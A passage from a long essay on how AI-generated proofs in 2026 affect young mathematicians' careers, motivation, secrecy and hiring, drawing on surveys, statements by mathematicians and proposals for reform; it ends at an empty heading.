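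If a hiring committee counts papers and AI makes papers quicker to produce, a candidate who spends three years on one difficult question looks worse than before. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites evidence that journals now receive more manuscripts with complex language and weak substance. Somebody has to review these, usually without pay. Young scientists could then spend the hours that AI saves them on writing and reviewing papers that few people want to read, and find the career less attractive even though every task had become easier. The remedy would be for universities to change how they judge scientists, which they could have done before AI existed.

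### Rivals and collaborators

Scientists who write with AI also risk losing skills they don't practise. The most direct evidence on how people's attitudes to AI relate to this comes from professional writers. In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed 403 of them in a range of jobs and measured how strongly each saw AI as a rival to outperform and as a collaborator. Earlier studies tended to treat these views as alternatives, but the same person can hold both strongly.

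Writers who saw AI as a rival put more effort into maintaining their skills and relied more on their relationships with colleagues, but they were less satisfied and under greater strain. Writers who saw it as a collaborator rearranged their tasks around it and reported higher productivity and satisfaction, but they did less to maintain their skills.

To study the two attitudes together, Varanasi and colleagues fitted a curved surface to the data instead of a straight line. The general form of such a model is

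outcome = b₀ + b₁R + b₂C + b₃R² + b₄RC + b₅C²

where R is the strength of rivalry and C the strength of collaboration. The squared terms allow an attitude to matter more, or less, at its extremes. The RC term shows whether the two attitudes together are associated with something beyond the sum of their separate contributions. The researchers can then read off the predicted outcome for any mixture of the two.

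In a simplified example with invented numbers and only linear terms, satisfaction is 4 + 0.5C − 0.2R and effort on skills is 4 + 0.4R, where C and R are attitudes scored from −1 (weak) to +1 (strong).

| Attitude to AI | Satisfaction | Effort on skills |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborator only | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Rival only | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Both | 4.3 | 4.4 |

Writers who strongly saw AI as both a collaborator and a competitor reported high productivity and high skill maintenance, and were only somewhat less satisfied than those who saw it purely as a collaborator. Varanasi and colleagues suggest designing AI tools with some friction, so that people keep competing with them a little.

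The researchers surveyed each writer only once, so the results cannot show what causes what. Skilled writers who already practise a lot may be most inclined to compete with a machine, and writers who never enjoyed drafting may be happiest to collaborate with one. The researchers also did not measure skill. They asked about efforts to maintain it, because people may not notice how much they have lost. The finding that collaboration leads to long-term loss of skill is therefore inferred from reduced practice, though the inference is reasonable.

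Unlike Go professionals, writers and most scientists have no rules that force them to work without AI, so they have to set their own. A research group could, for example, have its doctoral students do an analysis by hand before they see the AI's version. Supervisors who judged by their students' satisfaction would have little reason to require this, because in the writers' survey the most satisfied people did the least to keep their skills.

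## Young mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians are less protected from AI than laboratory scientists. AI can suggest hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, so laboratories still need people to run experiments. A proof, by contrast, requires no equipment, and a computer can check it line by line if a person or an AI model writes it in a formal language such as Lean. Young mathematicians also depend on new proofs for their careers. They spend about five years on a doctorate, in which they must solve a problem nobody has solved before. Then they take one or more temporary research posts (postdocs) and hope their theorems will win them a tenure-track job, which can become permanent.

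At the start of 2026, AI could prove minor results. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Students deciding that year whether to begin a doctorate, finish one or look for other work got very different advice depending on the month they asked.

### February to June

Early in the year, a school student who hoped to become a mathematician wrote to Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. The student asked whether mathematics would lose some of its magic once machines were much better at solving problems. The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Hairer called mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow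 seems to have received the same letter. He answered on 12 February in Computational Complexity's *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026), comparing AI to a graduate student in the first years of training. He advised the student to go into research "but be ready to pivot".

Hairer belonged to a team that tested AI on ten lemmas, intermediate results used to build larger proofs, from the team's own unpublished papers. In the team's trials, the best models the public could buy proved two. Within weeks, unreleased systems from OpenAI and Google had together proved about eight, at least in part, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Students who judged AI by the tools they could buy were therefore underestimating it.

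Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto was impressed by these results but cheerful. "I don't expect, five years from now, to be useless," he said. He argued that if mathematicians were given a library containing every possible proof, they would set to work on it at once, because their job is to understand things.

*Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), by a graduate student at Berkeley, describes a 2025 meeting where about 35 mathematicians, mostly professors and postdocs, wrote problems for what was meant to be the hardest mathematics test for AI. The stronger versions of ChatGPT solved many of the problems in 15 minutes.

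On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had settled a question that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946: if you place a number of points on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Four points at the corners of a square with sides one unit long give four such pairs, and the same four points arranged as two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements in which it grows faster than he conjectured. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said he would have accepted the result into any journal "without hesitation", according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work* (2026).

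Several experts told OpenAI that a proof that Erdős was right would have been much richer, because it would probably have needed new insights. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* adds that the model used known tools in a new place. Hairer's remark about new ideas could therefore still be true, but it gave students less comfort than it seemed to. Most young mathematicians get their first job by applying known tools cleverly to a hard problem, which AI could now do, rather than by inventing a new concept.

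In May, Pavel Etingof, a mathematician at MIT, still assumed that students would continue in mathematics. He advised beginners to use AI to learn more mathematics and to make sure they understood everything they discussed with it (Etingof, 2026). In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade a second round of the lemma test. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that four AI systems between them solved seven of the ten problems.

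### July to September

Mathematicians held their largest congress, which takes place every four years, in Philadelphia in July 2026. Days earlier, Anthropic's model Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 1884 conjecture about when one set of polynomials can undo another, with a counterexample short enough to fit in a social media post. Terence Tao of UCLA, probably the best-known living mathematician, told the congress that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Howlett writes in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (2026) that a few months earlier, any one of that summer's main results would have been enough to get a young mathematician a tenure-track job.

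Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 people at the congress, from famous professors to incoming graduate students. Many were still optimistic about their own work in the near future, which surprised the journalist, and a fair number said AI had helped them in limited ways.

On 1 August, OpenAI released ten more results in several areas of mathematics and computer science. A few days later it hosted about 40 mathematicians at its San Francisco offices to discuss what people would do once AI was better than them at research. Litt, who had been cheerful in the spring, gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics". He described a future in which nobody does good research and human expertise disappears. He thought this was unlikely, but said mathematicians had to act to prevent it. Tsimerman, who helped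 organise the meeting, had won a Fields Medal in July and announced at the ceremony that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety.

Students reacted more sharply. On 2 August Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, wrote that language models "pose an existential threat to the mathematical community", according to Coda Story.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. It is one of seven problems for which a foundation offered a million dollars each in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of the others. People immediately disputed who deserved credit, but few still doubted what AI could do. Two days later Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for the company Axiom Math, spoke to about 150 students and staff at Berkeley. "You might be graduating into a profession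 that might not even exist," he said, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). The audience was angry, and one student asked what they were supposed to take away from the talk.

On 21 September, OpenAI said that an internal model had settled more than 100 long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised even its own mathematicians, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). On her page *Mathematics and AI* (2026), the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg explains how this has affected doctoral training. Students learn by solving open problems, and hiring committees judge them by the problems they have solved. Goldberg thinks it is now very difficult, and probably impossible, to find a suitable problem for a student, because AI may solve an easier one first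 and the problems too deep for AI are likely to take decades. She says that many young people are leaving, which she doesn't blame them for, and that people with tenure don't face this problem.

This difference in security helps explain why older mathematicians often sounded more optimistic. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), one of them calls AI "a fantastic tool" for him "at this stage in my career". He had used it to prove theorems, write software and prepare his teaching. Students can use it for the same purposes, but they don't yet have a job like his.

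### October and November

On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI listed 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and included a complete Lean proof for 42%. By 10 October it had withdrawn three results and repaired 14. The company had tried its model on about 4,000 major open problems, so the roughly 234 listed as fully solved are about 6% of those it attempted.

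*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. The release included a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026) thought graduate students would suffer most.

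Some of the advice that followed was surprisingly upbeat. On 16 October Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, released "There's never been a better time to go into math", a 40-minute talk about what happens to people entering the field if AI becomes capable of most mathematical work. Three days later, a group of geometers published recommendations for doctoral students and supervisors. Their central principle is that people should decide which questions matter and check every AI result themselves. Torres (2026) covers both in *Simons Foundation AI math initiative, authorship disclosure norms, EditorCheck peer review audit*. Etingof had told beginners in May how to use AI. In *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026), he and the historian Slava Gerovitch argued that nobody could go on doing mathematics in the old way even if AI stopped improving that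 day, but they expect the profession to survive with different methods of hiring and training.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no human-readable version. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions would have run to more than 250,000 pages. The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library checked the proof and said the next day that they had "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Most of the October results needed only one prompt, but this problem, the hardest, still took one expert, Alpöge, who guided Claude through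 the work over many weeks.

Only a month earlier, Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together in about 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. A student who planned a career around his forecast, the best available, would have been wrong by more than twenty years.

### A survey that began in one department

The clearest evidence of how young mathematicians reacted to these events is *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, published on 29 October by three MIT graduate students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff. They had set out to survey their own department and send it a letter about the problems AI was causing, but their questionnaire spread to nearly 60 universities and drew 268 anonymous replies from graduate students and postdocs. Almost all the replies came before 6 October, so they reflect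 the summer's results and the Navier–Stokes announcement but not OpenAI's mass release or the Riemann hypothesis.

The central question was whether the respondent's chance of continuing in academic mathematics had gone up or down "over the last couple of months". The table combines figures from Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*. The "neither" column is calculated by subtracting the other two from the total.

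| Question | Negative | Positive | Neither | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher | 21% | Respondents (268 took part) |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more | 13% | Respondents (268 took part) |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier | 17% | Those who answered about job prospects |
| Using AI in research | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it | 14% | Those who rated their experience of it |

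Of the young mathematicians who answered, 76.5% said they would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they were working on, including 86 who would be very unhappy. Six would be very happy. While 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, only 8% had decided to do so and 56% were undecided. If all three percentages have the same base, about 17% had considered a change and decided against it.

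Respondents most often said they had chosen mathematics to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty. Solving problems came third. Three-quarters of the respondents had lost motivation, although AI that solves problems doesn't obviously take away the first two rewards, and Litt had argued in the spring that it would leave them intact. One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can inspect every plank and walk across safely, but if you have never climbed through the valley, you won't know why the bridge has to be there. For this respondent, understanding comes from searching for a proof.

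Respondents may also have lost some of their sense of competence. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote after the Navier–Stokes result that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned". Lee Sedol gave much the same reason for retiring from Go, but mathematicians, unlike Go players, have no tournaments that exclude machines.

The loss of motivation and the loss of job prospects make each other worse. In the invented example of the student deciding whether to train as a researcher, either loss alone was enough to turn her away, but raising the salary from 100 to about 105 (in thousands a year) would have changed her mind. If both happen, research is worth 0.20 × 125 + 0.80 × 80 = 89 to her, while the alternative is still worth 95, so universities would have to pay her 130 to change her mind.

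### Why they expect fewer jobs

One respondent, taking a university manager's view, said that a postdoc costs $40,000 a year, 20 times the $2,000 that buys a professor a good supply of AI computing. The comparison looks even worse for postdocs under Leech and colleagues' estimate that OpenAI's results cost $100 to $1,000 each, since $40,000 would pay for 40 to 400 of them. Nearly 70% of respondents worried that money for basic research in mathematics was moving to private AI laboratories.

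The comparison treats a postdoc only as a producer of theorems. Many postdocs also teach, and DeepTech expects the demand for teaching to protect jobs for a few years. A good young mathematician who directs AI well might also be worth more than before. But that applies to people who already know enough to direct the work, and many mathematicians learn how to do this in their first postdoc. Universities that cut these posts first would save money immediately but notice the damage only when they next needed to hire professors.

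Respondents also described losing papers while they were writing them. One said that several papers by a collaborator had become unpublishable as soon as the year's big AI results came out. The risk is hard to estimate, but a rough calculation shows how it builds up over a doctorate. Suppose a student's problem is about as hard for AI as the 4,000 that OpenAI tried, and each new model solves 6% of those that remain. If a new model arrives every six months, eight will appear during a four-year project. The chance that none of them solves the student's problem is 0.94⁸, or about 61%, so AI would solve the problems of about four students in ten before they finished. The true risk may be higher, because OpenAI chose major open problems and supervisors usually give students easier ones.

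Experienced researchers can be overtaken too, but they are better able to recover. Alessandro Masullo, an Italian mathematician, had worked alone on the Riemann hypothesis for nearly 12 years. His unpolished 940-page draft appeared on the day Alpöge released the AI proof, and within hours readers using AI had reported problems in the draft. By contrast, one of OpenAI's August results closed a gap between two earlier papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly wrote a follow-up that simplified the argument and built on it. Thom told The Washington Post that the new concepts had come from people engaging with the proof. He and Kun had worked in the area for years, so a student whose only project has just disappeared may not know enough to write a similar follow-up.

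The fear of falling behind also explains why people pay for tools they dislike. More than 60% bought AI subscriptions with their own money, and about 17% of the 268 paid $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT, which takes $2,400 a year out of a student's stipend or a postdoc's salary. If everyone applying for the same few jobs buys the same subscription, they all spend the money and nobody gains an advantage. Among those who described how they used AI, 85% searched the literature with it, 68% looked for mistakes and 54% proved specific results. Only 13% had used it to generate complete proofs.

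### Secrecy and supervision

Mathematicians have traditionally shared unfinished work, discussing half-formed ideas at the blackboard and ending their papers with open questions. This was fairly safe because a rival who heard an idea needed months to work it out and had little to gain by racing the person who shared it, but AI has cut that time to days or hours.

DeepTech recounts one respondent's story about a visitor to a research group. The group explained a problem it had been working on for months, and everyone agreed to tackle it without AI. A few days later the visitor emailed the group's leader a complete AI-generated proof. Other respondents said they had stopped discussing current projects on social media and at conferences, and no longer listed future directions at the end of their papers. Some had become careful in casual conversation with colleagues.

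Secrecy harms beginners more than established professors, because beginners learn which problems are worth trying by hearing others talk about them. Beginners also risk more by being open, since a doctoral student may have only one project, whereas a professor with ten can recover from losing one. Students who hide their work to protect it will get less help with it.

AI users do not always take advantage in this way. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes a team that was still working on a long calculation about the Monster group, an enormous algebraic structure, when another mathematician, Aluna, finished it in 43 hours. He had used an OpenAI model to find a better method, which the team thought would have taken them months to develop. He could have published alone, but invited them to write a joint paper. The case shows that traditional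 courtesy among mathematicians can survive, though the team had to rely on Aluna's goodwill.

Several respondents felt that relations with their supervisors had changed as well. Supervisors often told doctoral students who came with questions to ask the AI instead. This may be more discouraging than choosing to ask an AI, as junior engineers at Anthropic did when they took questions to Claude instead of their colleagues. Some young researchers said that professors had sent them AI-generated proofs to check, which made them feel like proofreaders for a machine. More than half of the respondents rated their department's response to AI as poor, and most departments had no clear policy on how much AI a paper could use or how committees should judge the result.

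### How much weight the survey can bear

If the 268 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 69.9% would be about 5.5 points either way. The larger problem is that they chose to answer. The survey averaged four or five replies from each of nearly 60 universities, so most people who could have answered did not. Suppose that only 40% of young mathematicians had become less likely to stay, but that they were three and a half times as likely as the rest to respond. They would then send 140 replies for every 60 from the others, or 70% of the total. A bias that strong is possible, because people who are upset about AI have more reason to answer a survey about it. Brandenberger and colleagues say that their sample is not representative. Most respondents were also in the United States, where mathematicians have had worries besides AI.

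The survey's central question measures only the direction of change, so someone whose chance of staying in academia fell from 60% to 55% counts the same as someone whose chance fell from 60% to 5%. Suppose young mathematicians had an average chance of 40% of staying. If each pessimist's chance fell by 10 points and each optimist's rose by 10, the average would drop to about 34%. If the shifts were 30 points, it would drop to about 22%. The survey results are consistent with both outcomes. Universities could cope with the first fairly easily, but in the second they would lose nearly half the people they would otherwise have kept.

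Funding cuts began before the AI results. New graduate enrolment across the sciences had already fallen in 2025, and American graduate programmes lost 200 mathematics doctorates to cuts in a single year, according to Boston Review. Cuts reduce the chance of an academic job, so respondents who were thinking about them would have answered just as gloomily. But AI is the likelier cause of most of the change, because the question covered "the last couple of months". The Jacobian, August and September results all fell within that period, while the cuts were already well known by July.

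The survey also needs a comparison with how many people leave academic mathematics in an ordinary year. Even among the biomedical researchers with prestigious fellowships mentioned earlier, nearly three-quarters had no tenured or tenure-track post after eight years. Mathematics could differ, because universities need many mathematicians to teach students of other subjects. If the rate in mathematics is even roughly similar, though, a large part of the 268 would have left without AI. The biomedical rate happens to be close to the survey's 70%, but it is the share of researchers without such posts after eight years, while the 70% is the share of respondents who changed their estimate of their own chances over two months.

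No other survey yet provides a firm check on the MIT survey. Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol published two questionnaires for mathematicians on 24 October, one with six questions and one with 14. Hagen (2026) says in *Informal questionnaire for researchers* that they are not rigorous and are meant to start a structured discussion in which respondents explain their position in the profession and the economy. Those explanations could help show whether people with secure jobs see AI differently, which the MIT survey could not test because it left out professors. The mathematicians interviewed in Philadelphia in July were more cheerful, but they had paid to attend a congress and spoke before the August and September results.

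### Where the effect will appear in records

Enrolment figures for autumn 2026 cannot settle whether AI is deterring students from mathematics doctorates, because most students who began an American doctorate that autumn had accepted their offers by mid-April, before AI solved the unit distance problem. Applications for 2027 close mainly in December 2026 and January 2027, so departments should have the first useful numbers early in 2027. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* suggests that a fall in graduate enrolment may be five to seven years away, because universities change slowly. That seems too long for a fall in applications, given how quickly undergraduates left computing, but about right for a fall in the number of new doctorates.

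A fixed number of places could also hide a fall in interest, as in shogi and radiology, while funding cuts would reduce enrolment even if just as many people wanted to study mathematics. Departments should therefore look at applications per funded place, offers declined and students who leave partway through. Students leaving would be the earliest sign of falling interest. *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, an essay by a critic of AI in mathematics, predicts that early-career mathematicians will leave en masse within five years. In the MIT survey, 8% had already decided to change course, which would be about 21 of the 268 respondents if everyone answered that question.

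Some young people are still eager to do mathematics, and to do it with AI. In August, students at Caltech announced a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to work on open problems for 40 hours. Anthropic gave them the $1 million in computing credits they had asked for. Tasmin Chu drafted a letter against the event, and about 2,000 mathematicians signed it. About 2,000 people also applied to take part or judge, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The applicants included people from outside mathematics, and applying for a weekend contest doesn't show that someone wants a career in the field. The two sides later agreed to change the contest so that teams would look for better proofs of known results.

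## Proposals for what human mathematicians should do

Most proposals for the future of the profession build on *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, a 1994 essay by the Fields medallist William Thurston. Thurston thought mathematicians should start by asking how they advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. When some colleagues suggested dividing the profession into people who speculate and people who prove, he replied that this encouraged the myth that progress is measured in theorems. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) quotes his statement that "what we are producing is human understanding".

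If Thurston was right, a machine that proves theorems faster than mathematicians has not taken over their job. But universities and funders have never paid for understanding directly. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, calls theorems, proofs and courses the "residue" of mathematical work because they are the parts that can be counted, and so the parts that grants and promotions reward. Rewarding them did little harm while only people could prove theorems, because anyone who proved a hard one had to understand a good deal. Now that AI has made theorems easier to produce, mathematicians need another way to show that they understand something, and someone willing to pay them for that understanding.

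### Collective statements

The Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics came out of a workshop in Leiden in September 2025. According to Etingof and Gerovitch, it lists five values of mathematical research and describes how AI threatens each of them. One of its recommendations makes it a duty for mathematicians to explain AI results in public. Harris (2026), a co-author of the declaration, gives one reason in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. He says that company publicity, which the media often repeat uncritically, gives a distorted picture of a subject whose main goal is understanding. More than 3,000 people have signed the declaration. Gowers attended the workshop but did not sign, and he writes in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that concrete disagreements were not his main reason.

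When OpenAI released its ten results in August, it followed some of the declaration's standards by supplying Lean proofs and not claiming human authorship. Collas was only partly satisfied because the manuscript mentioned human help but named nobody, so a mathematician with a question about the argument had no one to write to.

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists issued a sharper statement, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories included Pierre Deligne, Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Martin Hairer, who had been reassuring about the subject's future earlier in the year. They objected to companies using open problems as a benchmark. They wrote that a solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, and that other mathematicians then spent years simplifying it until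 it could go into a textbook. Supervisors also choose problems mainly to develop their students' skills. The medallists fear that mass-produced "true/false" answers, announced hastily and without proper credit to earlier work, "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

More than 7,200 people had signed "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" by 16 September, but not everyone was persuaded. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compares famous problems to finding a ship's longitude, once a great scientific challenge and now a job for GPS that nobody misses doing by hand. The comparison works for mathematics that people want for the answer. But according to *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Terence Tao has said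 that in most of pure mathematics, people pose problems because looking for the solution and then studying it develops the field, not because they desperately want the solution. A machine that supplies only the answer would not provide most of that benefit.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters more than results, but he complains that mathematicians themselves built the system that rewards results. Departments count papers and citations, and he thinks it strange to do this for decades and then blame machines for becoming "extraordinarily efficient" at producing results. He also thinks the medallists wasted a chance by writing that the profession would need to adapt "in several ways" without naming any.

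Public statements have had little influence on AI companies so far. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026), whose members include Gowers, Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten, announced its formation on 21 September. It began its first advice by saying that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. Two weeks later OpenAI published hundreds of results from an internal model. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accuses the company of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research" and says that mathematicians never asked for the work.

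In a statement on 13 November, the leadership of the German Mathematical Society wrote that mathematics is not a closed system that training can exhaust, as it might exhaust a board game, and that mathematicians do more than check what machines produce. DeepTech reports that they also called on the whole community to immediately improve conditions for young researchers, who are under the greatest pressure to prove themselves.

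### Hiring people for more than their papers

Hiring committees have long treated a paper in a prestigious journal as evidence of ability. Journal editors now seem to be agreeing to judge a paper by its mathematics, regardless of how much of it AI produced. This standard is reasonable for a journal, but it means a committee can no longer tell from a publication list what a candidate can do.

Etingof and Gerovitch want the profession to abandon what they call its "ownership culture", in which a mathematician's standing depends on proving things first and publishing them. They would evaluate mathematicians on understanding, judgement, vision and communication. Papers would still count but would not be decisive, and committees would rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work. Someone who had an AI write a proof and never studied it would struggle at a blackboard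 when asked why the theorem fails without one of its assumptions. For graduate teaching, Etingof and Gerovitch also propose research labs where a group thinks through a problem together and checks the AI's output.

Moritz Kassmann, a German mathematician, made a similar argument in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung. He said that until the end of August, hiring and promotion still depended mainly on who had proved a theorem first. He would give more weight to explaining clearly, building a community and opening new directions.

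This reform could also reduce the secrecy that young mathematicians describe. If doctoral students' careers depended on explaining ideas well, they would lose less when someone else published first and would benefit from discussing their ideas.

Live assessment takes a lot of time, though. If a department received 300 applications for a post and three professors talked to each applicant for an hour, the interviews would take 900 hours of staff time, about half a working year for one person. In practice the department would have to draw up a shortlist first, probably from papers and from letters by well-known supervisors, so applicants would still need to do well on the old measures to get an interview. Conversation also favours confident speakers and people trained in departments with many visitors, whereas an unknown student anywhere in the world could get noticed for a strong paper.

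Doctoral students need a new standard too, since AI can now solve many of the problems supervisors used to give them. Gowers has suggested asking students to prove, with a language model's help, something that the model could not prove alone, and points out that this may be easier than the old requirement. Tasmin Chu repeats the suggestion in *Mathematicians need to act*. A drawback is that each new model raises this standard, perhaps more than once during a doctorate, just as it raises the skill a junior developer needs to be more useful than AI.

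### Refusing AI

Max Weinreich, a specialist in algebraic dynamics, makes "the case for total opposition" to AI in mathematics in a preprint, according to Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip*. He proposes that every college mathematics department form a committee on AI. Departments could restrict AI in student work, give AI-free papers more weight in promotion, spend more on seminars and conferences, and reserve some posts for mathematicians who do not use AI. He wants human mathematicians to "at least persist as a minority".

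Reserved posts would suit that aim. In an invented example, five posts attract 200 applicants, and one of the five is for people who do not use AI. If 20 applicants abstain from AI, each has a 5% chance, while the other 180 compete for four posts at about 2.2% each. That advantage leads more people to abstain, until 40 do and both groups have a 2.5% chance. If applicants cared only about their chances and nobody cheated, the share who abstained would settle at the share of posts reserved for them, here a fifth. Without reserved posts, people who abstain have to compete against rivals who publish faster.

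Chu goes further in *The AI dissenter viewpoint*. She wants mathematicians to stop asking AI to prove new theorems, at least until the profession has agreed on rules, and to limit how many papers a person may publish each year. She objects mainly on moral grounds, because every famous theorem that mathematicians prove with AI raises the value and influence of companies whose project she considers dangerous. She also borrows a comparison from Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill University, to answer the charge that refusing AI holds back progress. A doctor ought to use a tool that diagnoses twice as many patients with greater accuracy, but Goh and Chu see no such duty for most pure mathematicians, because nobody suffers if a theorem arrives later. Chu allows that the duty might exist in a few areas, such as work that would help build quantum computers.

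She concedes that a worldwide ban is unlikely to succeed, that people can lie about using AI, and that mathematics would advance more slowly without it. The possibility of lying matters most for Weinreich's scheme, because a committee that reserves a post for AI-free mathematicians has to know who they are, and a finished paper won't show whether someone used AI. The best available test would be a long conversation about the work, so reserved posts would depend on the kind of hiring that Etingof and Gerovitch propose. But a conversation would not catch someone who used AI and then learned the argument thoroughly.

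Another difficulty is that it is unclear whether an AI-free paper could cite results that used AI, as the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak points out in *Math after AI*, an August post on the blog Windows on Theory. Since November this has become a pressing problem in number theory, where many theorems assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved too. A number theorist who refused to rely on their proof would have to keep calling these theorems conditional while everyone else treated them as established.

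### Adapting without special protection

Barak thinks that mathematics without AI has no future as an academic field, because anyone who cares about its applications cannot ignore what AI discovers. He expects mathematicians to survive by changing what they do, as they have before. Nobles and rulers supported many early scientists, and governments began paying for pure research only from the seventeenth century. Pierre de Fermat practised law, and Isaac Newton ran the Royal Mint. Mathematicians have not always valued proving theorems most, either. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians won jobs by solving equations in public duels, and Euclid is more famous for organising known results than for discovering new ones.

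Barak offers two reasons for society to keep paying mathematicians. One is teaching, which he expects to matter more as AI becomes more powerful, since people need education to keep control of their future. The other is that the uses of pure research are hard to predict. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity. Number theory is now used to encrypt secret messages, and GPS depends on relativity. Because such uses take decades to appear, Barak argues, nobody could soon verify that machines were doing curiosity-driven research as well as people, so replacing people would be unwise.

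The history shows that mathematics can survive a change in who pays for it, but it is less reassuring for someone looking for a job, because rulers supported far fewer mathematicians than universities do now. Barak's argument from unpredictability is also a reason to keep some human researchers, but he doesn't estimate how many.

Etingof and Gerovitch are more specific about jobs. They note that some posts depend on endowments that universities generally cannot spend on anything else, and that teaching changes slowly, since students still attend lectures although excellent ones have long been free online. Mathematicians could also find work in AI safety, an idea they credit to Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA. In *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) recalls that almost all of his fellow students who could follow the ideas, but not as fast as the best, gave up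 on research. He now expects every mathematician to feel left behind in the same way. His conclusion is optimistic, but his recollection suggests a risk that mathematicians who feel this way will also leave research.

### Digesting proofs

The most popular proposal among established mathematicians is proof digestion, turning a proof found by a machine into an explanation that people can understand and use. Tao describes mathematics as moving from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance of them, while people may not be able to check and understand them fast enough. At the July congress he urged mathematicians to ask what their goals and values are, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

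Part of mathematicians' work would be checking AI-written proofs. 新智元's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts within a day because of one sign error. The model used +1 where the paper's own conventions required −1. With the correct sign, a count that had to be zero was not, so the theorem the proof relied on did not apply. The other two manuscripts used the same construction. The proof checker Lean would catch this kind of error, but fewer than half of the main results came with Lean proofs.

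Lean does not explain a proof, however. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere have begun writing a readable guide to the 17 million lines that prove the Riemann hypothesis, in the ordinary language of analytic number theory. Readers will want to know which ideas make the proof work, whether its assumptions can be weakened and where else the method applies.

Someone also has to decide which results deserve this effort. Collas compares disproving a conjecture to pruning a branch, which does not show where the tree should grow. Choosing good definitions and questions gives that direction, and in August he thought that no AI system yet did this. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist who is founding a journal of AI-assisted mathematics, expects machines to give the answer first and people to work out the reasons afterwards, as often happens in physics and chemistry. He thinks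 the taste to tell which problems are worth studying will be the hardest ability for machines to replace.

### Who would pay for digestion

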